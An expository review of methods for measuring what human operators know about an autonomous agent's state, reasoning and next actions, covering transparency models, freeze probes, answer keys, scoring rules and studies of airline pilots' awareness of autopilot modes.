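# Measuring What Operators Know About an Autonomous Agent's State, Reasoning and Next Actions

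## What there is to know about an agent, and how knowledge of it is tested

A person who supervises a machine that plans its own actions, such as a robot, an autopilot or a software agent, has to know what the machine is doing, why it is doing it and what it will do next. Suppose a soldier is on an exercise with a squad that travels on foot with a supply robot. The robot is driving itself to a rally point when it meets an obstacle, leaves the road and starts across a field. The soldier is watching the treeline for threats and also has a small display, with icons for the robot's current action, the factor that weighs most in its planning (such as time or fuel) and the resources the detour will probably use. Someone then stops the exercise, blanks the display and asks the soldier what the robot is doing, why it left the road and how much fuel it will have when it arrives.

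U.S. Army researchers have run experiments much like this with a simulated robot called the Autonomous Squad Member, which Chen, Lakhmani, Stowers and colleagues (2018) describe in *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness*. Such questions are useful to an experimenter because they have right answers. The simulation records the robot's action, the factor that decided it and the forecast that went with it, so the experimenter can check the soldier's answers against that record.

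### Awareness of the situation and awareness of the agent

Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, call this kind of knowledge situation awareness. Most use the definition by Mica Endsley, an engineer who set out her theory in 1995. She treats it as a state of knowledge about a changing environment, with three levels: perception of what is present, comprehension of what it means, and projection of what will happen next. *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact on Key Human-Autonomy Teaming Variables* (Bhaskara, 2017), a review for Australia's defence science agency, retells Endsley's example of a military pilot. The pilot sees three enemy aircraft flying close together in a certain place (perception), works out what the formation suggests about their objectives (comprehension), and judges from their behaviour how likely an attack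 is (projection). Each level depends on the one before it, so a pilot who missed the third aircraft will probably misjudge the formation too.

A supply robot is part of the soldier's environment, but it also has its own picture of that environment, which can be wrong. The soldier may know that there is an enemy position beyond the field but not that the robot's sensors have missed it. Or the soldier may know that the robot is detouring to save time but not have noticed the ditch ahead. So a test of the soldier's awareness of the surroundings is a poor guide to their awareness of the agent, and vice versa. Agent awareness is the part of situation awareness that concerns the agent itself. It covers the agent's state, reasoning and next actions, and what the agent has and hasn't detected, including about people. For example, the squad robot's display showed the robot's estimate of what its human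 teammates were doing.

### What a display shows and what a person knows

In *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (SAT), Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014) set out what an operator's display should contain to support situation awareness. Their SAT model sorts this information into three levels. Level 1 covers the agent's current state, goals and proposed actions. Level 2 covers its reasoning and the constraints it considered. Level 3 covers its projections: the consequences it predicts, the plan's chance of success, and how uncertain those forecasts are. They define agent transparency as how well an interface lets an operator comprehend the agent's intent, performance, plans and reasoning.

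The model has three main sources. Its levels come from Endsley. The second source is the belief-desire-intention framework that Rao and Georgeff described in 1995 for software agents. An agent in this framework holds beliefs about the world, desires (the goals it could pursue) and intentions (the goals it has committed itself to). It revises its beliefs as information comes in, then selects a goal and carries out a plan. An agent built this way therefore has definite contents that can be shown on a screen. For the supply robot, the blocked road is a belief, reaching the rally point is a desire, and the detour is part of an intention.

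The third source is a 2004 review of trust in automation by Lee and See, who found that trust rests on a machine's purpose, process and performance. Chen and colleagues illustrate these with an unmanned vehicle. Its purpose might be to detect threats along a route. Its process is what the algorithm actually does, such as only watching an area or identifying threats within a certain distance. As for performance, the operator should know, for example, that the vehicle tends to be unreliable on a certain kind of terrain. This is a general fact about the vehicle, which an operator could learn in training and remember for years. Researchers call such lasting beliefs about how a system works a mental model, and distinguish them from knowledge of the system's state at one moment. SAT displays may show both kinds of information, so anyone who writes questions about such a display has to decide which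 kind to ask about.

An older scheme, which Lyons published in 2013, divides the same subject more finely. Lyons wanted a robot to convey four things to people: its purpose, its current task and progress, how it analyses information and makes decisions, and how it senses its surroundings. Bhaskara repeats a good example of why it helps to know how the analysis works. A robot locates emergency zones by combining satellite images with readings from ground sensors. If somebody has tampered with the ground sensors, an operator who knows that the robot uses them can see that its conclusions are suspect and take over. Lyons also wanted the robot to convey its understanding of who does which job and of whether the human is tired or distressed.

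Bhaskara describes transparency as "an operator's awareness" of an agent's behaviour, reliability and intention, which would make the claim that transparency improves awareness true by definition. Chen and colleagues apply the term to the display, so under their definition the claim could turn out false. A screen may show the robot's reason for leaving the road while the soldier misses it, misreads it or has forgotten it a minute later. A study of whether transparency works therefore has to vary what the display shows and separately measure what the person knows. Few early studies did both. Of the five studies Bhaskara could find in 2017 that varied an agent's transparency, only one measured situation awareness.

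Endsley's levels and the SAT levels share their numbers, which doesn't help. The table sets them side by side for the supply robot.

| Level | Endsley: what the person knows | SAT: what the display shows | A question that tests the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | What is present and in what state | The agent's state, goals and proposed actions | What is the robot doing now? |
| 2 | What it means for the person's goals | The agent's reasoning and constraints | Why did it leave the road? |
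| 3 | What will happen next | Predicted outcomes, chance of success, uncertainty | How much fuel will it have at the rally point? |

The rows line up only roughly. Endsley's levels are cumulative, while Chen and colleagues describe theirs as different aspects that a designer can supply separately. An operator short of time, for example, may need only the proposed action and the projected outcome, without the reasoning. Information at one SAT level can also improve awareness at other levels. In the squad-robot experiment, people answered questions about the robot's reasons better when the screen also showed its projections. Perhaps the projections helped them infer the robot's goals. An experimenter who adds projections to a display but asks only about the future will miss part of the effect.

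Richard Pew distinguished ideal, attainable and actual situation awareness, and Charles Billings took up the distinction in his commentary in Garland and Endsley's conference volume *Experimental Analysis and Measurement of Situation Awareness* (1995). Attainable awareness is what a perfect observer could reach with the available information, and actual awareness is what a fallible person has at that moment. If actual awareness falls short of attainable awareness, Billings wrote, the fault lies in how the system presents its information or in how the operators were trained. If attainable awareness falls short of the ideal, the information isn't available, sometimes because the designer never thought the operator would need it and sometimes because the designer wanted to keep the operator from meddling. A more transparent display raises attainable awareness, but whether it also raises actual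 awareness has to be tested.

By 2018, Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues had proposed a two-way version of their model, in which the human and the agent each disclose their goals, reasoning and projections, and the human can correct the agent's at any point. Suppose an agent plans around three constraints and its display lists them. An operator who has seen an intelligence report may know that one no longer applies and can tell the agent to drop it. Without the list, the operator might never learn that the plan was worse than it had to be. The extended model also includes feedback loops, in which a new plan changes the agent's reasons and forecasts, and a failed forecast makes it plan again. A correct answer about the agent can therefore go out of date within seconds, so an experimenter measuring awareness must know what was true when the question was asked.

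### Ways of finding out what an operator knows

*Measuring Situation Awareness* (Moens et al., 2026) reviews 14 systematic reviews, which cover more than 477 studies, and identifies 38 different tools. It groups them into probes, self-ratings, observer ratings and physiological measures.

A probe is a question with a checkable answer. In a freeze probe, the experimenter stops the task at a moment the operator can't predict, hides the display and asks about the situation at that moment. The best-known version is Endsley's Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT). In a real-time probe, the task continues with the display in view, and the experimenter may present the question as ordinary radio traffic. Response time then matters as well as accuracy, because an operator who already knows the answer doesn't have to look for it.

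Critics of freeze probes object that people facing a blank screen can report only what they remember, which may be less than they knew how to find. Defenders reply that knowledge in active use survives a short pause. Even so, Moens and colleagues found more evidence of validity for SAGAT than for any other tool, and suggest it as current best practice, with a warning about its usability. They found little psychometric evidence of any kind for most of the other tools.

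Self-ratings are easy to collect, since the operator only fills in a scale, such as the Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART), on how well he or she understood the situation. But people do not know what they have missed. In the 1995 volume, Herbert Bell and Wayne Waag reported ratings of 238 F-15 pilots by their supervisors, their fellow pilots and themselves. Supervisors' and peers' ratings correlated at about 0.9, but the pilots' self-ratings correlated with the others' at only 0.45 to 0.57. The ratings concerned a pilot's general ability rather than a given moment, so they are indirect evidence about SART. They do suggest that a self-rating measures something close to confidence, which is useful to know when operators understand less than they think.

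Behavioural signs let the experimenter test knowledge without asking questions. Bell and Waag put 40 of their pilots through simulated air battles with events staged to force a reaction. At 35 nautical miles, for example, the enemy fighters dived and manoeuvred sharply to break the defenders' radar contact. Two retired fighter pilots watched and scored each participant's actions. Their scores correlated at 0.56 with ratings from the participants' own squadrons, which is fairly good but far too low to treat the two as interchangeable. Physiological signs such as eye movements are even less direct. Zhang, Yang and colleagues reviewed the research on them in *Physiological Measurements of Situation Awareness* because it was unclear which ones track the direct measures.

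It is circular to infer from an operator's mistake that awareness was lost, then cite that loss to explain the mistake. Billings raised this objection in 1995 and added that "you cannot measure or quantify an abstraction", though he accepted research into what an operator knows about particular features of a situation. Probes test that knowledge, and they avoid the circularity because their answer key does not depend on how the operator performed. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness*, a 2026 meta-analysis of 87 studies, reports a moderate association between awareness and task performance, so many people perform well without knowing much about the situation, and some perform badly despite knowing a great deal.

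### Workload and trust

Experimenters who test agent awareness usually also measure two other things. The first is workload, the mental effort a task demands. Most studies measure it with the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), a questionnaire on which people rate their own effort, frustration and so on. Like awareness, workload has to be inferred. Gary Reid, who worked on workload measurement for the U.S. Air Force, told the 1995 conference about a subject who did the same laboratory task on a Friday and again on the following Monday, after spending the weekend ill in bed, and rated Monday's session as far more demanding. Reid left open whether the measure was faulty or the task had really become harder for that person.

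These studies should measure workload because each item added to a screen gives the operator more to read. Chen and colleagues expected workload to rise with transparency, but hoped that well-integrated graphics and having the agent make forecasts for the operator would offset some of the increase.

Trust is the operator's attitude towards the machine, roughly the expectation that it will do its job. Designers want calibrated trust, which matches how reliable the machine is. Chen and colleagues describe this using four outcomes from signal detection theory. Accepting a correct recommendation is a hit and rejecting one is a miss. Accepting a wrong recommendation is a false alarm, and rejecting it and putting it right is a correct rejection. (They allow for a fifth outcome, in which the operator rightly distrusts the agent and then makes a different mistake.) Too little trust produces misses,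 and too much produces false alarms. They do not expect transparency to raise trust in every case, since a clear view of an unreliable agent ought to lower it. To show that a more transparent display is an improvement, a study therefore has to show that people accepted the good recommendations and rejected the bad ones, not only that they gave higher trust ratings.

### Agents built on language models

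Most of this vocabulary was developed for aircraft and ground robots, but Bhaskara's definition of an agent covers any hardware or software that operates for a sustained period without human intervention, communicates with people or other agents, perceives its environment and reacts to it, and acts ahead of events in pursuit of a goal. This includes language-model agents, in which a language model plans and takes actions with tools such as a browser, a code editor or a file system, often for long stretches while its user does something else. The user sees a trace, which is a record of plans, actions, stated reasons and summaries. A trace can be sorted by SAT level much as the squad robot's icons can, and the soldier's three questions apply with almost no change of wording.

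The answers are harder to establish. The squad robot's display is designed to get its reasons from the planning software that selects the action. The reason in a language-model agent's trace is more text from the same model, and it may not match what produced the action. An experimenter must therefore find out why the agent deleted a file before asking a user to explain the deletion.

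## How to write and score a question about an agent

The experimenter has to choose the questions before preparing an answer key. A supply robot's software holds thousands of values at any moment, and most are useless to the soldier walking beside it. The usual way to choose is goal-directed task analysis. As Endsley explains in *Determining SA Requirements*, the analyst identifies the goals the operator must achieve, the decisions those goals involve and the information required for each decision. Haffaci (2021), writing about ship pilots, contrasts this with ordinary task analysis, which studies what the pilot does. The difference matters for people who supervise machines, because they may need to know a good deal even when they do nothing for twenty minutes.

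The goals and decisions come from interviews with experts. In *Goal Directed Task Analysis*, Endsley (2024) recommends drafting whatever parts of the goal tree are clear, then using each new interview to fill gaps and rearrange branches. Experts tend to focus on different goals, so a tree based on one interview will probably be lopsided.

*A Study on Human-Swarm Interaction* (Wattearachchi, Lakshika and colleagues, 2025) gives a full example, based on a search task. Twenty simulated robots look for a target that gives off a signal. They can't detect certain hazards, such as a spreading fire, so the operator reads messages about these and marks the dangerous squares on a tablet. The operator can also swipe to push nearby robots along. One goal is to find the target within five minutes. Its sub-goal is to bring many working robots close to the target, which requires the operator to decide whether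 enough time is left to get them there. To decide, the operator needs to know the positions of the robots and the target and the time remaining (perception), the number of robots already close and the speed and direction of the others (comprehension), and how many more can arrive in the next few seconds (projection). The second goal, keeping damage down, adds facts about hazards and about lost and trapped robots. The analysis yields 25 facts in total, and participants answered 14 questions about them in each of two pauses.

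Two people who supervise the same machine may need different lists of things to know. *The Situation Awareness Framework for Explainable AI (SAFE-AI) and Human Factors Considerations* (Sanneman and Shah, 2022) describes a hypothetical rover that searches another planet for water, with an engineer watching its health and a scientist watching its experiments. Both need to know which experiment comes next. Only the engineer needs to know the battery level, so a test should not mark the scientist down for not knowing it.

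Starting from goals also guards against bias when comparing displays. If the experimenter takes the questions from the screen that shows more information, its users will score higher partly because the other screen never showed the answers.

### Asking what an AI system did, why, and what it would do

Sanneman and Shah wrote their framework for explainable AI, the field that tries to make the behaviour of AI systems understandable to the people who use them. They sort explanations by the kind of awareness each should support:

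- Level 1 covers what the system did or is doing, including its inputs and outputs.
- Level 2 covers why it did so, and what the action means for its goals.
- Level 3 covers what it will do next, what it would do in a similar case, or what would have to change for it to act differently.

One proposed way to test whether an explanation has worked is a test like SAGAT that covers only the AI's behaviour, with questions drawn from the goal analysis. Researchers often used weaker measures, such as asking people to rate their own understanding of how an algorithm worked.

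The framework resembles the SAT model, but Sanneman and Shah move an agent's goals from Level 1 to Level 2, because a goal can explain an action. They also widen Level 3 to include counterfactual cases. An operator might reason forwards (if I forbid the field, which way will the robot go?) or backwards (what would have kept it on the road?). Atakishiyev, Salameh and Goebel (2024) adapted the framework to self-driving cars in *Incorporating Explanations into Human-Machine Interfaces for Trust and Situation Awareness*. They covered only Levels 1 and 2, reasoning that passengers care more about the scene they are passing through. That may be fair for passengers, but a supervisor who might have to take over needs some idea of what will happen next.

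A "why" question should state the alternative it is asking about, because people who ask for an explanation usually have one in mind, which the literature calls a foil. "Why did the robot leave the road?" could mean "rather than wait for someone to clear the obstacle", and the answer might be that time was short. It could also mean "rather than go back and take the other road", and the answer might be fuel. If the question doesn't state the alternative, two operators can give different correct answers and only one will match the key. The same question also reveals that the robot has left the road, so questions about the state should come first. Wattearachchi and colleagues' questionnaire had no back button, which prevents people from using a later question to correct an earlier answer.

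It's easy to label a question Level 2 when it tests something simpler. For the rover's engineer, Sanneman and Shah suggest asking for the battery level (Level 1), the power needed to reach the next site (Level 2), and whether the battery will last through the drive and the experiment there (Level 3). Their Level 2 question asks for a quantity, but by their own definition it would be closer to "Why is the rover taking the longer route?"

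The same thing happens in *FleetScape* (Xu, Garcia and colleagues, 2026), which tested drone pilots supervising up to 15 simulated drones that were inspecting buildings. For the comprehension question about drone status, pilots had to say why each stopped drone had stopped. But when a drone lost its satellite signal, the system halted it with a "Low GPS" notice, so a pilot could answer by remembering the notice. A harder question would be what two stopped drones had in common, such as a patch of poor reception beside one tower.

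### What goes into the answer key

For questions about the agent's state, the experimenter can usually take the answer from the simulation log at the moment of the pause. There may be two possible answers, the agent's true state and the state shown to the operator. Xu and colleagues deliberately added an error of up to three metres to the drone positions their simulator sent to the pilot's headset. Suppose a drone is one metre from a wall and the headset shows it three metres away. A pilot who answers "three metres" has read the display correctly but is wrong about the drone. Scoring answers against the displayed position tests how well pilots read the display, while scoring them against the true position tests whether they know the drone is in danger. Logging both positions lets the experimenter tell whether a wrong answer came from misreading the display or from an error in the display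 itself.

To write an answer key for questions about why an agent acted, the experimenter needs access to the process that selected the action. This is fairly simple with the inspection drones, because each one ranks the unfinished building surfaces by distance and takes the closest that has the fewest drones on it. The experimenter can look up why a drone went where it did. The imaginary rover follows a learned policy, so its code may not contain the reason for a turn. The experimenter can instead save the situation, change a single factor and run the policy again. If the rover originally took a detour but takes the shorter route with a fuller battery, the battery level was a cause of the detour. This method can miss causes when there is more than one. If low battery and rough ground were each enough to produce the detour, changing only one of them would not change the route.

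Some causes are more abstract than a battery level. Many agents are built to maximise a reward function, a formula that scores situations by their features:

reward = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + …

Each f is a feature and each w is the weight the agent gives it. For the rover, the formula might be five times the scientific value of a rock minus twice the hours of driving. How to probe a person's grasp of such a function within SAGAT is an open question, according to *An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff in Human-Centered Explainable AI* (Sanneman, Tucker and Shah, 2023). The answer key is the agent's true reward function, but a person's beliefs can be compared with it in more than one way. An operator who thinks the weights are ten and minus four has both numbers wrong but would predict every choice correctly, because doubling all the rewards doesn't change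 which option scores highest.

Sanneman and colleagues measured understanding of a reward function through its features and through the behaviour it produces. They compared each measure with how much error a simplified explanation introduced into the reward. The feature measure tracked that error in both of their tasks, but the behaviour measure tracked it in only one. Researchers who use one measure therefore can't assume that the other would have given the same result.

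Projection is harder still, because the outcome is not yet known at the pause. The experimenter could wait for it, but the operator may change it after going back to work. Xu and colleagues therefore asked how many drones were likely to stop within the next minute "if the operations continue unchanged". To score that question strictly, the experimenter would need to run a copy of the simulation for another minute without the pilot, and repeat the run many times because signal errors in the simulator are partly random. If three drones stopped in 60 per cent of the runs and two in 30 per cent, the experimenter would still have to decide whether "two" deserved any credit.

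Xu and colleagues used a simpler rule, scoring a projection answer 1 if it was coherent with the reason the pilot gave for it and 0 if it wasn't. This rewards sensible reasoning and avoids penalizing pilots for bad luck. But a pilot who had forgotten that a drone was nearly out of battery could still score 1 by giving a coherent reason why it would keep flying. Their projection scores are therefore not directly comparable to their perception scores, which depend on the log.

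The agent's own forecast can also serve as the answer key, but only for questions about what the robot expects to happen. If the question is what will happen, a soldier who has noticed a ditch ahead and expects the robot to be late would lose a mark for knowing more than the robot. Scoring a counterfactual question calls for a rerun with the changed condition. This is feasible in a simulator, but it is less informative for an agent that may act differently each time, such as one built on a language model.

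### Turning answers into scores

The simplest score is the proportion of questions answered correctly. With multiple-choice questions, some of those answers will be lucky guesses. The standard correction subtracts a fraction of the wrong answers:

corrected score = right − wrong / (k − 1)

Here k is the number of options per question. Suppose an operator faces 20 questions with four options each, knows 8 of the answers and guesses the other 12. On average, 3 of the guesses will be right and 9 wrong, for a raw score of 11. The correction gives 11 − 9/3 = 8, the number of answers the operator knew. With yes-or-no questions, like the one about whether the rover's battery will last, the correction subtracts a full point for each wrong answer.

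The formula assumes that every wrong answer is a blind guess, but in tests of agent awareness many aren't. A pilot misled by the display will choose the wrong option confidently, and the formula then deducts marks for lucky guesses the pilot never made. Wattearachchi and colleagues instead dealt with guessing by telling participants to choose "I don't know" if they were unsure. This also separates ignorance from false belief, which matters because a supervisor who doesn't know the battery level can look it up, while one who wrongly believes it is full has no reason to look. The drawback is that cautious people will choose "I don't know" more often than bold people with the same knowledge.

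Some questions have a set of things as their answer, such as the faults now affecting a robot. For these, Xu and colleagues used an overlap score, also known as the Jaccard index:

score = |G∩R| / |G∪R|

G is the true set and R is the operator's response. The score is the number of items in both sets divided by the number in at least one. If the true faults are {battery, sensor} and the operator names {battery, radio}, one item is in both sets and three are in at least one, so the score is 1/3. Naming only the battery would have scored 1/2, because the false alarm about the radio increases the denominator. An operator who named all ten faults on a list would catch both real ones but score only 2/10.

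Asking an operator to list the items in a set is usually better than asking how many there are. An operator who thinks drones 3 and 8 have stopped, when in fact 5 and 11 have, will still correctly answer "two" when asked how many have stopped.

An experimenter needs to handle two problems with the overlap score in advance. If there are no faults and the operator names none, the formula gives zero divided by zero. That answer is perfect, so it is sensible to score it as 1. Wattearachchi and colleagues met a similar problem when they asked people to mark squares on a map, and added a "Not applicable" option for cases with nothing to mark. The formula also gives every item equal weight, so missing a drone that is about to hit a wall lowers the score as much as missing one that is parked.

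The score a person can get by guessing also changes with the number of correct items. In Xu and colleagues' study, one question asked which of the site's five buildings had drones at work. A pilot who always answered "all five" would score 0.4 when two buildings were active and 1 when all five were. Scores on this question rose with fleet size. Xu and colleagues attribute the rise to the live scan of the buildings on the display, but larger fleets may also have been working on more buildings at once, which would make "all five" a better guess.

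The last decision is whether to combine the levels. Suppose two operators each answer four questions per level:

| | Perception | Comprehension | Projection | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator A | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 0.75 |
| Operator B | 3 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 0.75 |

The averages are identical, but operator A can barely predict what the agent will do. A is therefore a much worse choice if the job is to step in before the robot runs out of power. In the drone study, too, the average changed much less than one of its parts. As the fleet grew from 5 to 15 drones, the mean score for mission progress fell only from 0.76 to 0.70, while its comprehension part fell from 0.85 to 0.58.

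The levels may also differ in how strongly they correlate with performance. Among Wattearachchi and colleagues' 31 participants, perception and projection scores each correlated at about 0.6 with how near the robots got to the target, while comprehension scores correlated at 0.32. These figures come from the participants' second attempt, which the researchers chose partly because it produced more significant correlations, so the figures probably overstate the relationship.

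Separate scores are less precise. Xu and colleagues asked each projection question three times per fleet size and marked each answer 0 or 1, so a pilot's score on a question could only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1. With six pilots, changing one answer moves the group's mean by more than five percentage points.

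## Pilots and autopilot modes: simulator studies, eye tracking, surveys and accident reports

Since the 1980s, airline pilots have supervised machines that carry out their own plans. A modern airliner's flight management system (FMS) can fly almost the whole route from takeoff to landing, so the pilots mainly give it instructions and watch how it carries them out. Earl Wiener, who surveyed pilots of these aircraft, summed up their most common questions as "What is it doing?", "Why did it do that?" and "What will it do next?" The soldier with the supply robot has the same three questions. Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, a collection of papers for NASA, added a fourth that arose only once automation could change its own settings: how in the world did we get into that mode?

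### How an autopilot changes mode

A mode is a way of flying the aircraft. In the vertical navigation mode of a Boeing 737-300, for example, the computer follows a profile of altitudes and speeds the pilots typed in earlier. In level change mode it climbs or descends to a single altitude the pilot has dialled into a panel. In vertical speed mode it holds a chosen rate of climb or descent. The pilot selects a mode by pressing a button on that panel. The flight mode annunciator, a row of abbreviations on each pilot's main flight display, is a better place than the panel to check which mode is in force. It shows the modes now controlling the aircraft and any that are armed, meaning they will take over when some condition is met.

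The system also changes modes without a command. It may switch from climbing to holding altitude when the aircraft reaches its target, or it may change modes to protect the aircraft. For example, if a pilot in vertical speed mode sets too steep a climb, the aircraft loses speed, and the 737's system switches to level change mode to keep the speed safe. The rate of climb can then change sharply without further input from the pilot.

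Indirect changes are harder to follow, because the pilot does give a command but it has an additional effect. Sarter and Woods describe one that contributed to the crash of an Airbus A320 at Bangalore in 1990:

1. The aircraft came within 200 feet of an altitude the pilot had selected earlier. The system switched itself to altitude acquisition mode, the phase in which it levels off.
2. The pilot selected a lower altitude. To start an "open descent" a pilot would normally also pull the altitude knob, but during altitude acquisition the new number is enough, and the system changed to open descent mode.
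3. In that mode the engines go to idle and the system controls speed by raising or lowering the nose. It ignores any altitude limits that the pilots programmed earlier.
4. Without engine power, the aircraft could keep the selected speed only by descending very steeply.
5. The crew discovered the problem about ten seconds before impact. With the engines at idle, that was too late to recover.

Sarter and Woods infer that the pilot can't have known the aircraft was so close to its earlier target, and so wasn't expecting the mode to change and may not have looked at the annunciator. This is plausible, but their evidence is what the aircraft did and a trade magazine's account of the investigation, so Billings's objection about circular reasoning applies.

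The pilot seems to have lacked mode awareness, which means knowing which mode an automated system is in and how it will behave in that mode. Earlier research on modes dealt mostly with devices such as word processors, where a mode error happens only when someone gives a command meant for a different mode. An autopilot in the wrong mode keeps flying, so a pilot can make a serious error by doing nothing. Researchers call it an automation surprise when the automation does something its pilots didn't expect, or fails to do something they did expect.

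### Surprises that pilots could report

Sarter and Woods used a questionnaire to ask pilots about surprises they remembered. They sent it to 887 pilots who flew the 737-300 for one airline, and 135 replied. About two thirds agreed that the automation still did things that surprised them, and 45 per cent agreed that it had modes and features they didn't understand. Agreement with the second statement was 54 per cent among pilots new to computerised cockpits and 11 per cent among those who had already flown another aircraft with one, although that experienced group had only 19 pilots.

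The pilots' descriptions of what had happened to them were more useful than their ratings. Vertical navigation caused the most trouble. In 25 reports pilots said they couldn't picture the path the computer had calculated, and in nine the aircraft had failed to start down at the point the display showed. One crew worked out that air traffic control had earlier told them to level off at 29,000 feet instead of 31,000, and that they had never corrected the cruise altitude in the computer. By then their speed had dropped from 280 to 190 knots. When they started the descent themselves, the aircraft dived at 6,000 feet a minute to get back to the computer's path. Another 28 reports concerned mode changes that no pilot had commanded. A further 54 concerned differences between the three versions of the software the airline used, since an entry that one version accepted could be invalid in another.

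These counts do not give a rate, since nobody knows how many flights they came from, and the 15 per cent of pilots who replied may have been those with a surprise to report. Even with a higher response rate, pilots can report only the surprises they noticed. If the system changes mode and the aircraft happens to do what the pilot wanted anyway, the pilot has nothing to report. Likewise, a pilot who has never had to abort a takeoff has had no occasion to discover a gap in their knowledge about aborted takeoffs.

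Sarter and Woods looked for such gaps by observing ten crews in 15 simulator sessions as they trained to fly the 737-300. The instructor occasionally paused the sessions to ask questions or discuss what was happening. The crews quickly learned the standard procedures but had trouble explaining them. A pilot might correctly describe what the automatic throttles do during a normal takeoff, then be unable to work out what they would do during an aborted one. Sarter and Woods call this inert knowledge, meaning that the pilot can recite a fact but doesn't apply it when it's needed. A written exam can miss this problem if it only tests whether an operator can recite facts.

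### Questions and staged events in a simulator

In the next study, published in 1994, Sarter and Woods put pilots in those rare situations. Twenty airline pilots each flew a 737-300 training simulator from Los Angeles to San Francisco, which took about an hour. Fourteen had flown the aircraft on airline routes, and six were finishing their training for it. An instructor sat in the other seat and also played air traffic control. An observer behind them staged events such as equipment failures and asked questions during quiet parts of the flight, without pausing the simulator.

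Most pilots handled the routine work well. Fewer than six had difficulty with tasks such as changing the route or setting up a holding pattern. Unusual situations went much worse:

| Task | Answers of the 20 pilots |
|---|---|
| Say how to abort a takeoff at 40 knots | 4 included disconnecting the automatic throttles |
| Predict two key annunciations during takeoff | 5 named both, 12 named one, 3 named neither |
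| Say when go-around mode becomes available during landing | 5 knew the altitude |
| Say how to leave approach mode once it is following the runway's radio beams | 3 knew all three ways, 7 knew none |

The takeoff question depends on how the automatic throttles behave below 64 knots, when they push the engines towards takeoff power and undo any manual change. If a pilot pulls the throttles back at 40 knots without disconnecting the automation, they may move forward again. Sixteen pilots left out disconnecting it. When the observer asked directly whether they would disconnect the automatic throttles, three realised their mistake. Of the four who had included the step, one thought it was standard procedure and didn't know what it was for.

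Elsewhere in the collection, Sarter and Woods describe this as pilots managing an aborted takeoff, but the pilots only said what they would do. The question therefore tests their mental model of the throttles, not their mode awareness. Asking pilots to predict the annunciations comes closer to testing mode awareness, although a pilot who had memorised the takeoff sequence could do it without looking at the display.

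To test whether pilots would notice a failure, the observer switched off the glideslope, the radio beam that guides the aircraft down to the runway, while the aircraft was following it at about 3,000 feet. The glideslope indicator and the steering bars vanished from the main display, and a warning flag appeared only on a standby instrument. Some pilots took several minutes to notice, although they were looking straight at the main display. Sarter and Woods didn't measure the delays, so this result can't be turned into a detection rate. They also report that 54 per cent of pilots could say what the failure would do and that 15 per cent knew how its effects would differ below 1,500 feet. Those percentages can't come from 20 pilots but do match 7 and 2 out of 13, so it seems that some pilots never answered the questions.

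Pilots also revealed misunderstandings without being asked anything. Five of the six trainees entered a new target, such as an altitude, but forgot to engage a mode that would act on it. They did this nine times in all. Two of the fourteen experienced pilots made the same mistake, once each. Sarter and Woods suggest that pilots were treating the system like a colleague, who would understand a new altitude as an instruction to go there. The mistake is fairly good evidence of that belief, because the pilot entered a target and then waited for the aircraft to respond. In most events, behavior is weaker evidence of what a pilot believes. A pilot who doesn't react to a mode change may know about it and have decided that it doesn't matter yet, which is why Sarter and Woods recommend following staged events with a debriefing.

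They preferred staged events to freeze probes because a pilot can infer from a question what is important. Asking for the current mode prompts a pilot to think about it, and nobody asks on an ordinary flight. But the questions in their own study also prompted pilots, as the three who corrected their takeoff procedure show. So the results in the table, if anything, overstate how prepared pilots would be in an emergency.

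Some pilots were unaware of gaps in their knowledge. "I never knew that I did not know this," one said in the debriefing. Sarter and Woods think the experienced pilots in particular were overconfident, because the simulator exposed more problems than the earlier survey had suggested. This evidence is indirect, since the survey and the simulator study used different groups of pilots. But there is good reason to expect overconfidence, because pilots can manage with a few familiar modes and rarely meet a situation that would show them what they have misunderstood.

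The same two researchers later studied the Airbus A320, which does more on its own than the 737-300, in a survey published in 1997 and a full-mission simulation published in 2000. Mode errors and surprises still occurred on the newer aircraft, and there seemed to be more situations in which pilots could intervene too late or not at all. This fits the researchers' earlier argument that failing to act is more dangerous when automation can act on its own.

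### Where pilots look

Unlike questions and staged events, eye tracking can show whether a pilot who missed a mode change had looked at the annunciator. A camera follows the pilot's eyes and records fixations, the moments when the gaze rests on one spot, so the researcher can tell which instrument the pilot was looking at and for how long.

A team from Boeing, NASA and the University of Illinois that included Sarter used this method to study Boeing 747-400 pilots. Mumaw (2000) described the design at a London symposium in *What's it doing now?*. Ten captains and ten first officers from two US airlines flew a one-hour simulated flight from San Francisco to Los Angeles, using their airlines' own checklists. An experimenter acted as the second pilot. Air traffic control changed the runway, cruising altitude and speed, and twice ordered a turn or a clearance change that took the aircraft out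 of a programmed mode, which the pilots then had to restore. After the flight, the team tested what each pilot knew about the automation.

The team also planted false annunciations, with the display showing the wrong pitch mode twice and the wrong throttle mode once. Because they knew exactly when each error appeared, they could check whether the pilot had looked at it. This is an odd test of mode awareness, because if only the annunciation changed, a pilot who overlooked it still had the right idea of what the aircraft was doing, while one who believed it was misled. The false annunciations therefore test whether pilots compare the display with what they expect, which is a slightly different skill from knowing the mode.

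Mumaw wanted to know whether monitoring fails because pilots scan the instruments badly or because they don't know what to expect from the system. The team's results, published in 2007, point to both. Pilots spent far more time looking at basic flight information than at indications of what the automation was doing. They often failed to confirm on the annunciator that a mode they had selected was active, and often missed automatic mode changes. Sometimes they looked at an annunciation but didn't work out what it meant for the aircraft. Gaps in their understanding of complicated modes contributed, as did displays that made the system's behaviour hard to see.

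That last finding means that eye tracking has to be combined with something else. The possibilities for any one mode change are these:

| | The pilot reacted correctly | The pilot did not react |
|---|---|---|
| Looked at the annunciator | Probably read and understood it | May have misread it, failed to see what it implied, or decided it could wait |
| Did not look | Knew from another source, such as the aircraft's motion or a colleague | Probably missed the change, but may have expected it and seen no need to act |

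Only the top left cell is fairly safe to interpret. *Limitations on the use of eye-tracking data to understand operator awareness* warns about both rows, because people can fixate on an indication without being aware of what it means and can be aware of something they never fixated on. The paper recommends adding other measures, such as the pilot's own account or control movements. It also questions scoring performance by scan pattern, the order in which pilots look at instruments. Researchers have validated only a few patterns, for a small set of values on the main flight display, so there is often no correct order to compare a pilot's scan with.

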